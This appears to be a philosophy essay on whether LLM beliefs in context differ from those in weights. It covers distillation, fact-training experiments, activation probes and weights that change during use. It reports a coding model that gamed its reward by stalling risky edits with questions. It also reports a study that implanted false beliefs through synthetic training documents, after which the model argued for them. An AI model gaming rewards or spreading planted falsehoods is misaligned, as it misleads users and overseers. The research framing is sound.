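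Engineers train prompts into weights by a method called context distillation. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes the same model acting as both teacher and student. The teacher has a text in its context and uses it to answer questions. The student gets the same questions without the text, and training adjusts its weights so that it gives the teacher's answers. If the text gives Thursday as the day of a meeting, for example, the student learns to answer "Thursday" without the text. The training succeeds if the student behaves as though it had the text.

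*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a variant in which the student writes its own answers during training and learns to bring them closer to the teacher's. Distillation normally requires a separate round of training for every new text, which takes too long during a conversation. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) tries to avoid this repeated training by learning in advance a single mapping that can handle new texts.

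Distilling a prompt into the weights isn't always equivalent to having it in the context. *When Context Returns* (2026) found that a distilled model could do worse with the original text back in its context than without it. That would be strange in a person, since someone who knows that a meeting is on Thursday should be able to hear it again without getting confused. Adding a training objective that keeps the model's answers stable whether or not the text is present reduced the problem. The two routes can therefore differ in ways that matter to an interpretivist, but the difference is in how well the assistant uses the information, which gives us no reason to assign the belief to a different bearer.

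### How well a model uses what training adds

*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) compared putting invented facts in a model's prompt with training them into its weights. One such fact was that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. A small Qwen3 model gave answers consistent with the fact 91% of the time when it was in the prompt and 4% of the time when it wasn't. The researchers then removed the fact from the prompt and trained it into the weights, using either one sentence repeated in two formats or 24 varied examples.

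After the repetitive training, the model could often state a fact without being able to use it. When asked whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, it might answer that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C but fail to conclude that the container would melt. The share of answers that at least reflected the fact was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. After training on varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Peter Hase and colleagues had already tested in 2021 whether editing a model's beliefs also changed its beliefs about what follows from them. Such tests are essential for interpretivists, who hold that someone who can recite a sentence but never acts on it hardly believes it.

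Facts in the weights can also interfere with each other. O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on 20 facts, one after another, and then asked about the first 19. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when all the training was repetitive and 46% when it all used varied examples. In a further experiment, accuracy on an earlier fact depended almost entirely on the training for later facts. It was 8% to 9% when the next ten facts came from repeated sentences and 44% to 48% when they came from varied examples, regardless of how the model had learned the earlier fact. Repetitive training also changes the weights more, which may explain part of this difference. Training a model on the date of a dentist's appointment could therefore make it lose a belief about Thursday, whereas adding a line to a memory file leaves the other lines unchanged.

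The lost facts left traces. In 54 cases, a repetitively trained model failed every question about a fact but typically kept about 69% of the increase in log probability that training had given to a sentence stating it. Most of its wrong answers contained a fact from later in the sequence. The model is a little like Kate, who panicked in the exam, except that Kate wrote the right year. The researchers haven't shown that the lost answers can be recovered, so the trace may be only what is left of a vehicle that no longer supports a belief.

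### Beliefs that survive a challenge

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models believe false claims, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F). They supplied each claim to Llama 3.3 70B in three ways:

- They put it in a system prompt, choosing the most effective of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible.
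- They made targeted edits to the weights with a method called AlphaEdit.
- They trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true, together with 40,000 ordinary web documents.

The targeted edits worked poorly, much as the edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome had inconsistent effects. Prompts and synthetic documents both led the model to use most of the false claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. But when the researchers told the model to reason from first principles, or had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns, the prompted model often gave the claim up. The model trained on synthetic documents usually kept defending it, and sometimes tried to persuade Claude that it was true.

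A natural explanation for the prompted model's retreat, on the divided proposal, is that the model believed 350 °F was right all along and returned to that answer when challenged. But it is equally plausible that the instance believed this too and was only going along with the prompt, like the assistant playing a flat-earther. The example also differs from the one about Thursday's budget meeting, because the weights already contained a contrary answer about cakes but contain nothing about the meeting for the assistant to fall back on. The experiment therefore doesn't show that prompts always produce weaker beliefs.

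Training on documents didn't always produce a firm belief either. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. So a claim can be in the weights and affect what the model does without the model consistently believing it.

Slocum and colleagues also examined the model's activations with probes, simple classifiers they trained to separate true statements from false ones. Except for the most absurd claims, both prompts and documents usually led the probes to classify the false claim as true and the correct one as false. The result for prompts is surprising because the model readily abandoned those claims, and because Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompts to play a character barely changed such measurements. A prompt that argues for a claim may have a different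 effect from one that assigns a role. Either way, a probe classifying a claim as true isn't enough to show that the model's belief in it will survive a challenge.

In a stricter test, the researchers trained 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and searched for any direction in its activations that still separated truth from falsehood. They could detect most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. A meeting's new date would also come after that data, so if a company trained it into the weights with enough varied documents, this method might not distinguish it from the model's other knowledge.

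### Context as a temporary change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that, for any given token, context has the same effect on a layer as a particular change to the layer's weights. This may seem to remove the distinction between the context and the weights.

Let W be the first weight matrix in the perceptron that follows attention. Let a be the vector that attention would pass to W without the context, and b the vector it passes with the context. Then, provided that a isn't zero:

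W b = (W + D) a, where D = W(b − a)aᵀ / |a|²

Here aᵀ is a written as a row, and |a|² is the sum of the squares of its entries. The equation holds because aᵀa equals |a|², so D a = W(b − a). Adding W a to this gives W b.

For example, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 1).

- b − a = (0, 1), and |a|² = 1.
- Multiplying the column (0, 1) by the row (1, 0) gives a matrix D with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0).
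- W + D therefore has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by a gives (1, 1).
- W b is also (1, 1), so the changed weights have the same effect without the context as the original weights have with it.

Dherin and colleagues extended the proof to whole stacks of layers, where the change also includes an added vector. In a ten-layer network trained on simple regression problems, the two calculations agreed to within about a millionth. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory further but leaves models trained on language to later work.

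D depends on the token that the model is processing, so we shouldn't conclude that the user in A changes the weights when she types "Thursday", and that beliefs from the context are therefore in the weights too. Suppose that at another token a = (0, 1) and b = (1, 1). The D we calculated has no effect on this a, so W + D gives (0, 1) instead of (1, 1). The right change for this token has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0).

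Adding the two changes together would work for both tokens. But suppose the context makes no difference at a third token, so a and b are both (1, 1). The combined matrix gives (2, 2) instead of (1, 1). No other fixed matrix could work for all three tokens, because any matrix that turns both (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 1) must turn their sum, (1, 1), into (2, 2).

The model would need a different D for each token and never computes any of them, so D isn't a stored belief that the meeting is on Thursday. Only the keys and values last from one token to the next. The theorem also applies to an untrained network with random weights, so the equivalence alone isn't evidence of a belief.

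Dherin and colleagues looked for a single weight change that would be approximately right for every token. They fitted one to up to 100 queries in a one-layer network, and with enough queries it also worked well on new ones. A program could store such a change, but the stored change would be much like an adapter.

Some architectures really do store a matrix that a conversation builds up. In linear attention, a simplified version of the usual mechanism, the program can multiply each token's value by its key and add up the results:

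S = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

A later token with query q then receives S q. If "Thursday" has the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 1), it contributes a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). This matrix has the same numbers as our first D, but it doesn't depend on the later query, and the program keeps it as part of S. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) uses the term "fast weights" for this kind of memory, which changes as a model reads one sequence while its ordinary, slow weights stay fixed.

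### Weights that change during use

Praising a model in a chat normally doesn't change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. But some companies now update a model's weights frequently while people are using it.

Cursor, which makes programming software, uses conversations with users to update the weights of its coding model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. The rewards teach general habits rather than facts specific to one user. At one stage, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, and the company had to correct the reward.

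Everyone still gets the same weights after an update, so this is compatible with attributing standing beliefs to the model. But "the model" can no longer mean the function, because each update changes the function. If a service handled conversation A this way, the weights could change twice overnight before the user returned in the morning. The new weights couldn't use the old KV cache, so on Beckmann and Butlin's account a new instance would continue the conversation, even though "Thursday" would still be in the transcript.

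*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes research on other systems, which have a periodic "sleep" phase that transfers what they have learned in context to their long-term weights. The date might then be in the context on Monday evening and in the weights on Tuesday morning. On the divided proposal, the belief would change bearers overnight if those weights were shared, which would be an odd thing to say of a person whose brain consolidated a memory during sleep.

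Researchers have also built models whose weights change within a conversation. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) updates the last matrix in a model's perceptron layers as the model processes text. *Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proposes a second network that generates some of the weights from what a user supplies and keeps revising them during the session. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that adjusts its own weights. Jiajun Fan and colleagues tested the model by having it repair a damaged version of itself.

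If a service gave each conversation its own changing weights, A and B would no longer share all their weights. This is a problem for the third step in the argument for the divided proposal, on which the weights belong to the model and only the activations belong to a conversation. A defender could restrict that step to the slow weights, but the fast weights would still be a problem. While the user in A talks about slides, the date of the meeting can remain in A's fast weights without affecting what the model writes. The argument's first step is that weights encode standing beliefs, and under its bridge premise a belief belongs to whatever its vehicle is peculiar to. Together they imply that conversation A has a standing belief that the meeting is on Thursday, which contradicts the original proposal.
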